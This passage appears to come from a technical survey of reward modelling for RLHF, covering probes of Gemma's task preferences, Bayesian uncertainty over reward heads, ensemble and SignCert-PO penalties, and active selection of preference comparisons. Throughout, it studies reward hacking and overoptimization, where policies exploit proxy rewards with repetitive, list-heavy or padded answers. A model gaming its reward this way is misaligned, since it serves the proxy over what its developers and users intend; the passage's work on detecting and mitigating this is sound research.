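A reward inferred by IRL can explain a model's text even if the model computes nothing like that reward when it writes. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* looks for such a quantity inside Gemma-3-27B. The researcher repeatedly showed the model two tasks, let it choose which to complete, and used the choices to fit a utility for each of 10,000 tasks. The fitting method was similar to Bradley-Terry, but with a normal distribution in place of the logistic. The researcher then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the hidden state at layer 31 of 62, with only one task in the prompt.

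On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the fitted utilities and picked the preferred task in 77% of pairs. Predicting the fitted utilities perfectly would raise this to about 87% at most. Mathematically, the probe is a reward head trained on the model's choices instead of a rater's.

A probe could achieve this by recognising mathematics problems, which Gemma often chooses. The probe was therefore tested on topics left out of its training, where its correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a probe on the version of Gemma before instruction tuning and 0.35 for a small text-embedding model. After a reader objected that the embedding model was too weak a baseline, a larger one did almost as well as the untuned Gemma. General knowledge of what a task is about therefore explains a good part of the signal, though apparently not all of it.

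In a harder test, system prompts such as "You hate cheese" changed the model's choices so much that the new utilities correlated at only 0.11 with the old ones. The original probe, applied to the new hidden states, still predicted the new utilities with a correlation of 0.63, but it failed when the model played a sadistic character, with a correlation of −0.16. A direction that tracks the model's choices as an assistant may not track them when the model plays another character, and a reward inferred from one set of prompts could fail in the same way.

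### Does the reward guide behaviour?

A probe could predict choices, even under new prompts, without its direction helping to cause them. To test for a causal effect, the report added the direction to the hidden states at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. On 300 pairs where the model had no firm preference, this changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17%, while random directions had an average effect close to zero. This is evidence that the direction plays a modest causal role.

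The direction might instead make a task more prominent without making it more attractive, and a prominent task is more likely to come up in the response. One could test this by asking the model to choose a task to skip. Adding the direction should make the model skip the task less often if the direction represents attractiveness, and more often if it represents prominence.

Neither toxicity study intervenes on the hidden states of the model it examines. Training a new model on the recovered reward shows that this reward can produce similar behaviour, but many other rewards might do the same. The original model may also have learned only a set of response patterns rather than a reward. Steering the tuned model along the recovered weights would be a more direct test.

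An auditor could also test the method on a model with a planted quirk, such as one trained with a penalty for toxicity and a small bonus for mentioning a colour. A method that recovers the training reward should find the bonus, whereas a general toxicity classifier would miss it. To test whether the tuned model uses that reward, the auditor could then suppress the corresponding direction in its hidden states and check whether it stops mentioning colours while the rest of the text stays the same.

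## Training and selecting against many plausible rewards

A developer with a posterior over reward heads still needs a single score for each response, because best-of-n sampling ranks candidates by score and reinforcement learning uses scores to determine which responses to make more likely. Several rules can reduce the posterior to a score, and different rules can rank different responses highest.

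### From five heads to one score

Suppose we draw five heads from a posterior and use them to score three answers to the same prompt. Each score below is the answer's reward minus the reference model's average reward under the same head, because some of the rules depend on where zero is set.

| Answer | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
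| Detailed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Unusual | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Three simple rules pick three different winners.

| Rule | Plain | Detailed | Unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Minimum | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Ranking answers by mean reward takes no account of disagreement between the heads, so the unusual answer comes first. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean puts the detailed answer first here, and a large enough multiple would put the plain one first. Ranking by the minimum reward leaves no multiple to tune, but the minimum depends on how many heads we draw. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the lowest of 5 is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below and the lowest of 1,000 is 3.2 below.

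One can also take the worst case over a whole region of weights. For a single response and a linear head, this gives nothing new. If the region is the smallest convex shape that contains the sampled heads, the lowest reward is always at one of its corners, so the result is the minimum again. If the region is an ellipsoid around the posterior mean ŵ, shaped by the posterior covariance Σ, the lowest reward of a response with hidden state h is

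ŵ·h − ρ√(hᵀΣh),

which is the mean minus ρ standard deviations. The number ρ sets the size of the ellipsoid, and it can get very large. A bound that the reward of one response exceeds with 95% probability needs ρ = 1.64. An ellipsoid that contains the entire weight vector with 95% probability needs ρ = 2.4 for two weights and about 65 for 4,096. A developer who asks for 95% confidence in the weights therefore gets a far more pessimistic score than one who asks for 95% confidence in each reward.

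When the same weights must apply to every response, optimizing the worst case is different from taking each response's minimum score. Suppose a policy gives the detailed answer half the time and the unusual one the other half. Its average reward under the five heads is 2, 3, 4, 5 and 4.5, so its worst case is 2. This beats the plain answer's 1.5, even though the detailed and unusual answers each have a lower minimum, because the head that gives one of them a low score gives the other a high score.

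### When uncertainty raises the score

The usual Bayesian choice, as in IRD, is the posterior mean reward, because the objective is linear in the reward. Hahami and colleagues start instead by treating RLHF itself as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior over responses, and exp(r/β) is the likelihood that a response with reward r is "optimal". Bayes' rule then gives the usual optimal policy.

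If the reward is uncertain, this calculation replaces the likelihood with its average over the posterior. The result is the policy that RLHF would produce for the reward

r_opt = β log E[exp(r/β)].

When the posterior for r is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the score. The exponential grows so quickly that the highest plausible rewards dominate the average. With β = 0.1, a standard deviation of 1 adds 5 to the score, so a response with that standard deviation and a mean reward of 0 would beat one whose reward is known to be 4.

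This bonus comes from treating exp(r/β) as a probability, which the raters' preferences don't require. The interpretation is also loose, as the paper acknowledges, because exp(r/β) can exceed 1 unless the rewards have an upper limit, which a Gaussian lacks. A developer who wants the highest expected reward for a given KL penalty should use the mean reward.

To get a penalty, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who can replace the posterior p with any other distribution Q, at a cost of β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The worst case is

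r_rob = min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p)} = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

For a Gaussian, the adversary does best by lowering the mean by σ²/β, which incurs a penalty of σ²/(2β). The score is the lowered mean plus this penalty, or μ − σ²/(2β). As with worst-case planning in IRD, the reason for scoring this way is that the posterior may be too narrow or centred in the wrong place.

The same formula includes the simpler rules as special cases. As β grows, r_rob approaches the mean, and as β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the minimum over the heads. For a Gaussian, it is the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance. The paper uses the same β for the KL penalty on the policy and the penalty on the adversary, which it says is for simplicity. It presents the resulting multiple of the variance as a principled default that needs no tuning. The default is a convention, however, because how far a policy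 should stray from the reference model and how much to distrust the posterior are separate questions.

The Gaussian formula can also be badly wrong when the heads' scores aren't Gaussian. The unusual answer in the table has a mean of 4 and a variance of 8. With β = 0.1, the formula gives it −36, although no head scores it below 0. The exact expression gives 0.16. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the Gaussian formula for small ensembles, because a handful of heads is too few to estimate the shape of the distribution well. Even the variance has a relative error of about 71% when estimated from five heads. A Laplace posterior avoids this sampling error because it gives the variance directly. The paper includes no experiments, so it gives no evidence about whether its default works better than a tuned multiple.

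### Uncertainty about a margin

All these penalties, like the intervals in *RewardUQ*, use the uncertainty of each response's own reward, even though the errors in two rewards partly cancel when one is subtracted from the other to get the margin.

The posterior fitted to three comparisons in the previous sections had mean weights (0.549, 0.505), variances of 0.525 and 0.331, and a covariance of 0.094. Under this posterior, two responses with hidden states (3, 1) and (2, 2) have almost equal mean rewards, 2.15 and 2.11, with standard deviations of 2.37 and 2.04. If the errors in the two rewards were independent, the difference between the rewards would have a standard deviation of 3.13. Its actual standard deviation is √(0.525 + 0.331 − 2 × 0.094), or 0.82. The two rewards have a correlation of 0.94, because plausible weights that give one response a high reward usually give the other a high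 reward too.

With β = 0.1, the Gaussian penalty subtracts 28.1 points from the first response and 20.9 from the second. This puts the second about 7 points ahead, so the optimal policy almost never writes the first. Yet the posterior contains no such preference, since the margin is 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.82.

Subtracting a reference hidden state before computing the variance removes most of this distortion. If the reference model's responses average (2, 1), subtracting that average leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), with standard deviations of 0.72 and 0.58, and the penalties fall to 2.6 and 1.7.

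Features of the prompt can also distort a penalty on the standard deviation. Suppose both responses share such a feature, its weight is independent of the other two weights, and it adds 25 to both variances. The standard deviations rise to 5.53 and 5.40, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.33 to 0.13, although the responses have not changed. A penalty on the variance avoids this problem because both variances rise by the same amount.

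The same reasoning applies to whole policies. Suppose a new policy changes the answers to 1,000 prompts, and each new answer's margin over the old one has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average margin has a standard deviation of 0.03. If they all come from uncertainty about the weight on length, the average margin has a standard deviation of 1. Penalizing each response separately would treat these two cases alike, although the second is much riskier. Applying the same worst-case weights to every response would distinguish them.

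*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues against using one worst-case reward head for all responses. It considers every head within a distance ε of the trained one and shows that using the worst of them lowers the objective by ε times the length of the policy's average hidden state. The paper objects that this correction has the same direction for every response, however reliable each response's reward is. Part of the problem is that the formula measures the length of the average hidden state from zero, an arbitrary point. Subtracting the reference model's average hidden state first would turn the correction into a penalty for moving away from that model's typical features.

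### Ensembles and shared errors

The early experiments used ensembles of reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared using the mean of the models' scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a seven-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. Each ensemble had five smaller models that differed only in their random seeds. In half of the experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

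With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, all three rules beat a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The mean showed overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but the minimum and the variance penalty never did. With PPO, these two rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

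In the experiments with noisy labels, the variance between the ensemble's members grew about 2.5 times during PPO when the policy maximised the mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty that used a multiple of 0.1. Adding a KL coefficient of 0.01 lowered the variance slightly further. At that coefficient, the default multiple proposed by Hahami and colleagues would be 50, which is 500 times the one used. They suggest that tuned multiples may compensate for badly calibrated variances, but a gap this size also shows that the theory is little help in choosing a good multiple.

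All five members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles started from the same pretrained network, so they could share any mistakes built into it, a weakness their design could easily miss. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each network five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

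The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but they differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. When one model picked the best of n responses, models with the same pretraining also scored its pick too high, while models with different pretraining scored it clearly lower. Two models with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. Agreement among models that share pretraining is therefore weak evidence that a response is good.

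Comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant, which can differ between the models in an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues needed to give the models a common baseline before they could use the minimum or median of their rewards. They added a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls the pair's average reward towards zero in every model.

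Ensembles of separately pretrained models did best. In one best-of-n test on summaries, the three-billion-parameter models produced these win rates against the original policy:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% |

The choice of rule for combining rewards mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. Taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and the cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller models on the summarisation task. These results, from reward models trained on human-labelled data, favour caution less than those of Coste and colleagues. However, the evaluation was automatic, and some of it used a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. Separate evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimisation than evaluation with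 that reward model.

Even separately pretrained reward models shared some errors. After training with a reward for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when policies were trained with the ensemble, and policies trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries with few numbers, which left little room for factual errors. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. The members extrapolated in the same way far from the training data, so a penalty based on their disagreement did not penalise the changes.

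### Laplace-LoRA with best-of-n sampling

A posterior fitted around a single reward model can assign high uncertainty to an unfamiliar response, which avoids having to train several models and measure their disagreement. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* tried this by applying Laplace-LoRA to a 70-million-parameter reward model. The paper illustrates overoptimization with a policy trained for too long against an ordinary proxy reward model. When asked for a company that gives back to its community, the policy wrote a long, repetitive text about ensuring quality, compliance and integrity. This text scored 7.1 under the proxy and −0.9 under the gold model.

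The main experiment drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and subtracted a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance from each reward. In best-of-n sampling with the ordinary reward, the gold score eventually fell as n increased. Both penalties improved the score, and the variance penalty did slightly better at small n. Using the mean reward of an ensemble also beat using a single model, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble helped further. The paper shows these gains only in graphs. It also claims success with RLHF in its conclusion, but reports experiments only on best-of-n sampling.

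The formula for combining the two methods probably understates the uncertainty. It treats the members' errors as independent, so averaging five members with a variance of 1 each gives a variance of 0.2. But all five were trained on the same comparisons, so their estimates are all uncertain in any direction those comparisons don't cover. The formula also leaves out the disagreement between the members' predictions. Tuning the multiple can correct the average size of the penalty, but not how it differs between familiar and unfamiliar responses.

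### How far the head must move

*Mitigating Reward Hacking* introduces SignCert-PO, a method that changes how much each response affects training. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. In Dr.GRPO, the variant the paper uses, this difference is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so if the sign is wrong, training pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

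Let A_j be the advantage of response j, h_j its hidden state and h̄ the group's average hidden state. Changing the head from w to w + δ changes the advantage by δ·(h_j − h̄). The fastest way to flip the sign is to move δ directly along this difference, so the shortest distance that does it is

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

The distance Δ_j is small when a response's reward is close to the group's average or when its features are unusual for the group. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, which gives the worst advantage that any head within a distance ε could assign, meaning the lowest value for a positive advantage and the highest for a negative one. Uncertainty therefore doesn't always count against a response, whereas it does with the other penalties.

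The method sets ε for each batch so that a chosen fraction q of the responses (40% when q = 0.4) have distances below ε. These responses get a negative multiplier, so training pushes them in the opposite direction from the one the reward model indicates.

Suppose a group has three responses with hidden states (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 0). The average hidden state is (2, 1), and the posterior from the worked example gives the results below.

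| Hidden state | Advantage | Distance Δ | Posterior standard deviation of the advantage | Probability that the sign is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 22% |
| (2, 2) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 19% |
| (1, 0) | −1.05 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 15% |

With ε = 0.3, the multipliers are 0.45, 0.41 and 0.60. SignCert-PO gives the second response the smallest multiplier because its distance is the shortest. Under the Laplace posterior, however, the first response is the most likely to have the wrong sign, because the comparisons left the first weight more uncertain than the second.

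The two approaches differ in how they measure distance. SignCert-PO treats weight changes of the same size as equally plausible in every direction. If we replace its ball of heads with an ellipsoid shaped by the Laplace posterior, the distance becomes the size of the advantage divided by its posterior standard deviation, and the probability of a wrong sign follows from that ratio. The ellipsoid makes better use of the data, but computing it requires the comparisons used to train the reward model. SignCert-PO needs only the head and the new responses, so it works with a reward model that someone else has released. The paper derives this connection but does not test the ellipsoid version in training.

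Both approaches use differences from the group's average hidden state, so they measure uncertainty about margins.

### What SignCert-PO achieved

The paper tested SignCert-PO on summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and following general instructions (AlpacaFarm), again with a gold model in place of raters. For comparison, it retested the penalised ensemble of Coste and colleagues, using three reward models. It also compared SignCert-PO with BSPO, which keeps the policy close to behaviour that the training data support, and AdvPO, which uses a worst case over a region of rewards built from the training data. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

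| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr.GRPO | Penalised ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
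| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings, although its lead was small with the three-billion-parameter policies. With the smaller Qwen model on TL;DR, it did no better than ordinary Dr.GRPO and clearly worse than BSPO. It barely increased training time, while AdvPO made each step about 50% slower.

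The ensemble did much worse than the 2023 experiments would suggest. It lost to a single reward model in all four TL;DR settings, and the smallest policy ended up worse than before reinforcement learning. One of its summaries consisted largely of the word "help". This was an inexact replication, since the ensembles had three members instead of five, the members were smaller than the single reward model, and the penalty used the standard deviation instead of the variance. But member size doesn't explain the worst result, because an ensemble of three one-billion-parameter models reached only 5.9%.

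The largest gain was with Pythia 1B, where the win rate rose from 21.0% to 60.0%. But ordinary Dr.GRPO reached 55.8% during training before overoptimisation lowered it, so a developer who knew exactly when to stop could have obtained most of the improvement without the new method. Most of the gain also came from discounting responses with small advantages. Weighting responses by the size of the advantage alone, ignoring how unusual their features were, gave a win rate of 54.3%. Accounting for the geometry of the head added the remaining 5.7 points.

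There is still good evidence that the distance measures something useful. Responses with larger distances were more likely to have the same sign under the gold model. They were also more likely to keep their sign when the team added random noise to the whole reward model (rank correlation 0.72), even though the formula uses only the head. Two other judges, GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemma 3, also rated SignCert-PO well above Dr.GRPO. But SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty, as both methods collapsed when β was as low as 0.001.

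The results depend heavily on the fraction q. With Pythia 1B, q = 0.1 gave a win rate of 20.3%, no better than Dr.GRPO, and q = 0.4 gave 60.0%. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, q = 0.1 was the best setting and q = 0.5 lowered the win rate to 53.6%. Dr.GRPO did better than SignCert-PO when the reward model had more training data. With about 2.3 million generated pairs, enough for the reward model to overfit, Dr.GRPO reached 64.1% with Pythia 1B, while SignCert-PO reached at most 56.1%. The team chose the settings for every method by their gold-model win rate on the evaluation prompts. A developer without a gold model would have to choose q using new human judgements.

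## Choosing which comparisons to collect next

A posterior over reward heads can also help a developer decide which pairs of responses to send to raters. In the three-comparison example, the posterior gives response A a 35% chance of having a higher reward than response B. If a rater then prefers A, this chance rises to 58%, and if she prefers B, it falls to 19%. Her choice is informative because the plausible weight vectors assign it different probabilities.

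By contrast, two nearly identical responses might have hidden states that differ by (0.1, −0.1). The first has a 52% chance of having the higher reward, which rises only to 54% if a rater prefers it. The margin is close to zero under every plausible weight vector, so raters choose almost at random and their choices are hardly evidence for one vector over another.

### Three selection rules

For a candidate pair with feature difference u, let p_w = σ(w·u) be the probability that a rater picks the first response if the true weights are w. Three common rules look for the pair with the highest value of one of these quantities:

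- the expected information gain, Ent(E[p_w]) − E[Ent(p_w)], where Ent(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) and the averages run over the posterior
- the standard deviation of the margin, which is √(uᵀH⁻¹u) under the Laplace approximation
- the disagreement between sampled rewards, measured as the variance of p_w across weight vectors drawn from the posterior

Ent(p) is the entropy of the choice, which is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The expected information gain is the unpredictability of the rater's choice minus the part that would remain if we knew the weights.

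| | A and B | Nearly identical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Feature difference | (1, −2) | (0.1, −0.1) |
| Mean margin | −0.46 | 0.004 |
| Standard deviation of the margin | 1.21 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation of p_w | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.18 | 0.001 |

All three rules pick the pair A and B. The entropy of the choice between them is 0.98 bits, and 0.80 bits would remain if we knew the weights. For the nearly identical pair, both figures are almost exactly 1 bit.

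Some simpler rules pick the wrong pair. Uncertainty sampling chooses the pair whose predicted preference is closest to 50%, which is the pair of nearly identical responses. Choosing the pair that two sampled heads most often rank in opposite orders gives the same result. The heads disagree on the nearly identical responses 50% of the time, compared with 46% for the other pair, because tiny margins change sign easily.

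Choosing the pair whose margin has the largest standard deviation can mislead too, because this rule ignores the mean. Suppose one pair's margin has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and another's has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. The rule picks the first pair, although under nearly all plausible weights raters would choose the same response at least 95% of the time. Comparing the first pair once would reduce its standard deviation only from 1.500 to 1.496, while comparing the second pair once would reduce its standard deviation from 1 to 0.90. The other two rules pick the second pair.

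### Asking a designer to choose between rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* uses expected information gain to choose questions for the designer of a reward function. Suppose Alice wants a program to buy flights for her, and would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The best flight in training is a $7 nonstop, and a proxy reward that penalises stops and price finds it. Ordinary inverse reward design (IRD) can infer that she likes this flight, but not how she feels about flying overnight.

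Active IRD can offer her two reward functions that both ignore stops, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Her choice of the second shows that she will pay extra to avoid flying overnight, even though neither flight is the one she wants.

In this method, the designer answers two kinds of query. In a discrete query, she picks the best of a few reward functions, which she can do by looking at the behaviour each one produces. In a feature query, she sets the weights of one or a few features, while the algorithm fixes the rest at values that make her answer informative. The algorithm builds a discrete query by adding reward functions one at a time, choosing whichever most increases the expected information gain. It plans for a pool of 100 reward functions in advance so that the designer doesn't have to wait.

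The experiments used a simulated designer on two tasks, choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each and moving around a small grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five queries, even randomly chosen small queries led to less regret in new environments than full IRD. Repeating full IRD doesn't help much, since the designer keeps saying what is best in the same training environment. Active selection did substantially better than random queries, and building queries one reward at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random queries.

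The simulated designer followed exactly the model that the inference assumed, including the value of α, so real designers' answers might be less informative. The experiments also assumed that larger queries are no harder to answer. For a language model, a developer could answer a discrete query by choosing the set of responses she prefers, where each set is selected by a different head using best-of-n sampling from the same candidates.

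### Querying the most uncertain margin

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, select both the prompt and the two responses, choosing the combination whose margin has the largest standard deviation. They assume a linear head on fixed features and prove that choosing prompts at random can fail.

One counterexample to random sampling has N prompts with two responses each. The feature difference between the responses is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−0.5, 0.87). The true weights give every pair the same positive margin. If the number of comparisons T is much smaller than N, a random sample probably misses the odd prompt. The fitted weights then point along the first axis and rank the odd prompt's responses in the wrong order. With 10,000 prompts and 100 comparisons, this happens at least 98% of the time. Active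 Preference Optimization (APO) would reach the odd prompt by its second comparison, because the first would reduce the uncertainty about the others.

The proof measures failure by the worst prompt, but random sampling still ranks the other 9,999 pairs correctly. The proof is a good argument for active selection if rare prompts matter a lot, as they might in medicine, but a weak one if the developer cares about average quality.

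For their experiments, Das and colleagues simplified the rule by dropping the p(1 − p) factors from the Hessian. The raters' answers then don't affect the selection, so one could choose every pair before collecting any labels. They also picked each batch without updating the uncertainties after each pick, which can fill a batch with near-duplicates.

On film reviews, with GPT-2 as the frozen network and a sentiment classifier as the true reward, APO's reward model was more accurate after training on 5% of the 5,000 available pairs than one trained on a random 40%. On HH-RLHF, a policy trained with APO's reward model beat a policy whose reward model was trained on randomly selected pairs, 60% to 40%, as judged by a larger reward model. However, the team had built that training set mostly from close pairs, where they expected random selection to do badly.

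Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, take account of the mean as well. They compute a confidence interval for each margin and query the pair with the largest value of

(half-width of the interval) − |estimated margin|.

This score is positive only if the interval contains zero, meaning that the data don't yet show which response is better. With half-widths of two standard deviations, the earlier pair with mean 6 scores −3 and the pair with mean 0.3 scores 1.7.

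They compare the rules on a problem with d independent directions. The true margin is 1 in every direction except one, where it is a small number ε. Selecting by width alone spreads the comparisons almost evenly and needs about d/ε² of them to get every sign right. Their rule needs about d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 comparisons versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. But most of the savings come from efficiently resolving one close pair, where choosing the wrong response would lose only 0.1 in reward. A policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on the sizes of the margins, which this rule stops measuring once their signs are clear.

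Zhao and Jun tested the rule with a linear head on a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using the labels in HH-RLHF. Over 50 runs, it was consistently more accurate than random selection, uncertainty sampling, APO and the related D-optimal design, which selects comparisons to shrink the posterior's overall volume. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly, and uncertainty sampling caught up after a slow start. The new rule also chose better responses from sets of eight, as scored by two other reward models, though some of the confidence intervals for the improvement included zero.

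### Comparing the likely winners

A developer who wants to find good responses may waste comparisons by learning exactly how bad the poor ones are. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested a rule called double Thompson sampling, which avoids this. The rule draws one head from the posterior and picks the response that head scores highest. It then draws more heads until one scores a different response highest, and sends both responses to a rater. In the earlier table with five heads, no head ranks the plain answer first, so this rule would compare the detailed answer with the unusual one.

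The team put an ensemble of ten small two-layer heads on a frozen Gemini Nano model. For each random prompt, the model wrote 100 candidate responses and the selection rule chose two. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the rater. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance reached with 30,000 pairs sampled directly from the language model. Selecting by the variance of p_w, which the team calls infomax, worked very well at first but later fell far behind. The team suggests that infomax kept selecting comparisons that were informative about rewards, whether or not they would help find the best response.

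*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* combines the two ideas, using a Laplace posterior over a head of about 512 parameters. It draws weights from the posterior and takes the response they score highest, then looks for a rival y that maximises

J(y) = κ z_win(y) + (1 − κ) z_var(y).

z_win measures the rival's apparent strength and z_var measures the variance of the probability that it loses, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the candidates. The rule selects only for strong rivals when κ = 1 and only for uncertain comparisons when κ = 0.

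For the language model task, the team used Pythia-70M to write responses to HH-RLHF prompts and also as the reward model. Another reward model, PairRM, served as the rater. The table shows the Pythia reward model's accuracy on new pairs.

| Comparisons | Random selection | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (three runs) | 56.1% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

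The paper doesn't report how many labels selection saved, and chance differences between runs are probably too large to estimate this reliably, since random selection did worse with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400. At face value, 1,400 selected comparisons did better than 3,500 random ones, which would be a saving of at least 60%. The team also trained about six million parameters in the last two layers, so a posterior over the head covers only a small part of what the model was learning.

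Disagreement between reward models can be a poor guide to which comparisons to collect next. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* used disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to choose its clips, and on some tasks this made the results worse.

The largest claimed savings come from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and its reward model together, updating both after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the current policy generated 16 responses, and the algorithm chose the pair with the highest variance of p_w across 100 heads. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

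With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this matched a standard method that had used 200,000, again with a simulated rater. Active selection was only part of the reason, since updating the models continually without it also did much better than the standard method, which collected all its comparisons from the original model before training. The paper also predicts that a million comparisons would match a billion under the standard method. This is closer to a conjecture than a result, because it extends the standard method's fitted curve to 5,000 times as many comparisons as the experiments used.

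### Features that the hidden state does not carry

These rules detect only the uncertainty that the posterior represents. Suppose two answers cite different court cases, one real and one invented, and the network gives both the same hidden state. Their feature difference is zero, so every head gives the pair a margin of zero, and the margin's standard deviation is also zero. Raters who check the citations would always prefer the answer that cites the real case, but every rule treats the pair like "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and never selects it.

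More comparisons can narrow the posterior around a wrong reward function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* tested this by assuming a linear reward during inference when the true reward depended on products of features. The posterior became narrow, but regret in new environments stayed high. Inference that allowed for products worked well, even though the designer answered questions only about linear rewards.

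If the hidden state carries a feature that the training data lack, new comparisons can fix the gap. *Active Inverse Reward Design* suggests designing new environments that include such features. With a language model, developers can write new prompts or draw candidates from the current policy, as Asghari and colleagues do. The two rankings added in Breakout helped in the same way.

Training the whole network could add a missing feature to the hidden state, but the selection rule can't target comparisons that would reveal it, because all the heads read the same vector. One way to detect a missing feature is to ask several raters about some pairs that every head scores as a tie. If these pairs really are ties, ten independent raters will all pick the same response in only about one pair in 500. Frequent unanimity would show that raters care about something the hidden state leaves out, though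 someone would have to read the responses to identify it.

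## Difficulties at scale: features, raters and shifting data

More comparisons narrow the posterior whether or not its assumptions are true. If the assumed model of the rater is false, the posterior concentrates on the weights that best predict the raters' choices under that model, and these can be far from the weights that people intended.

### A narrow posterior around the wrong weights

Suppose people value each unit of accuracy at 2 points of reward and don't care about length. Raters read 60% of pairs carefully and choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for this reward. They skim the other 40% and always pick the longer response. A developer who doesn't know about the skimming fits an ordinary linear head to equal numbers of three kinds of pair. With unlimited data, the best-fitting weights are 1.24 for accuracy and 1.05 for length.

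| Feature difference (accuracy, length) | Raters who pick the first response | Predicted by (1.24, 1.05) | Predicted by the intended (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 53% | 55% | 88% |
| (1, 1) | 93% | 91% | 88% |
| (0, 1) | 70% | 74% | 50% |

The false weights predict the choices well and the intended weights predict them badly, so each comparison multiplies the odds in favour of the false weights by about 1.17 on average. The odds reach about 100 to 1 after 30 comparisons and more than 10²⁰ to 1 after 300.

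Now take a concise, correct answer with features (4, 1) and a long, mostly correct one with features (3, 3). The intended reward gives them 8 and 6. With a wide prior, the Laplace approximation typically gives these results:

| Comparisons | Length weight (mean ± standard deviation) | Probability that the concise answer has the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.05 ± 0.48 | 17% |
| 300 | 1.05 ± 0.15 | 0.1% |
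| 30,000 | 1.05 ± 0.015 | practically 0% |

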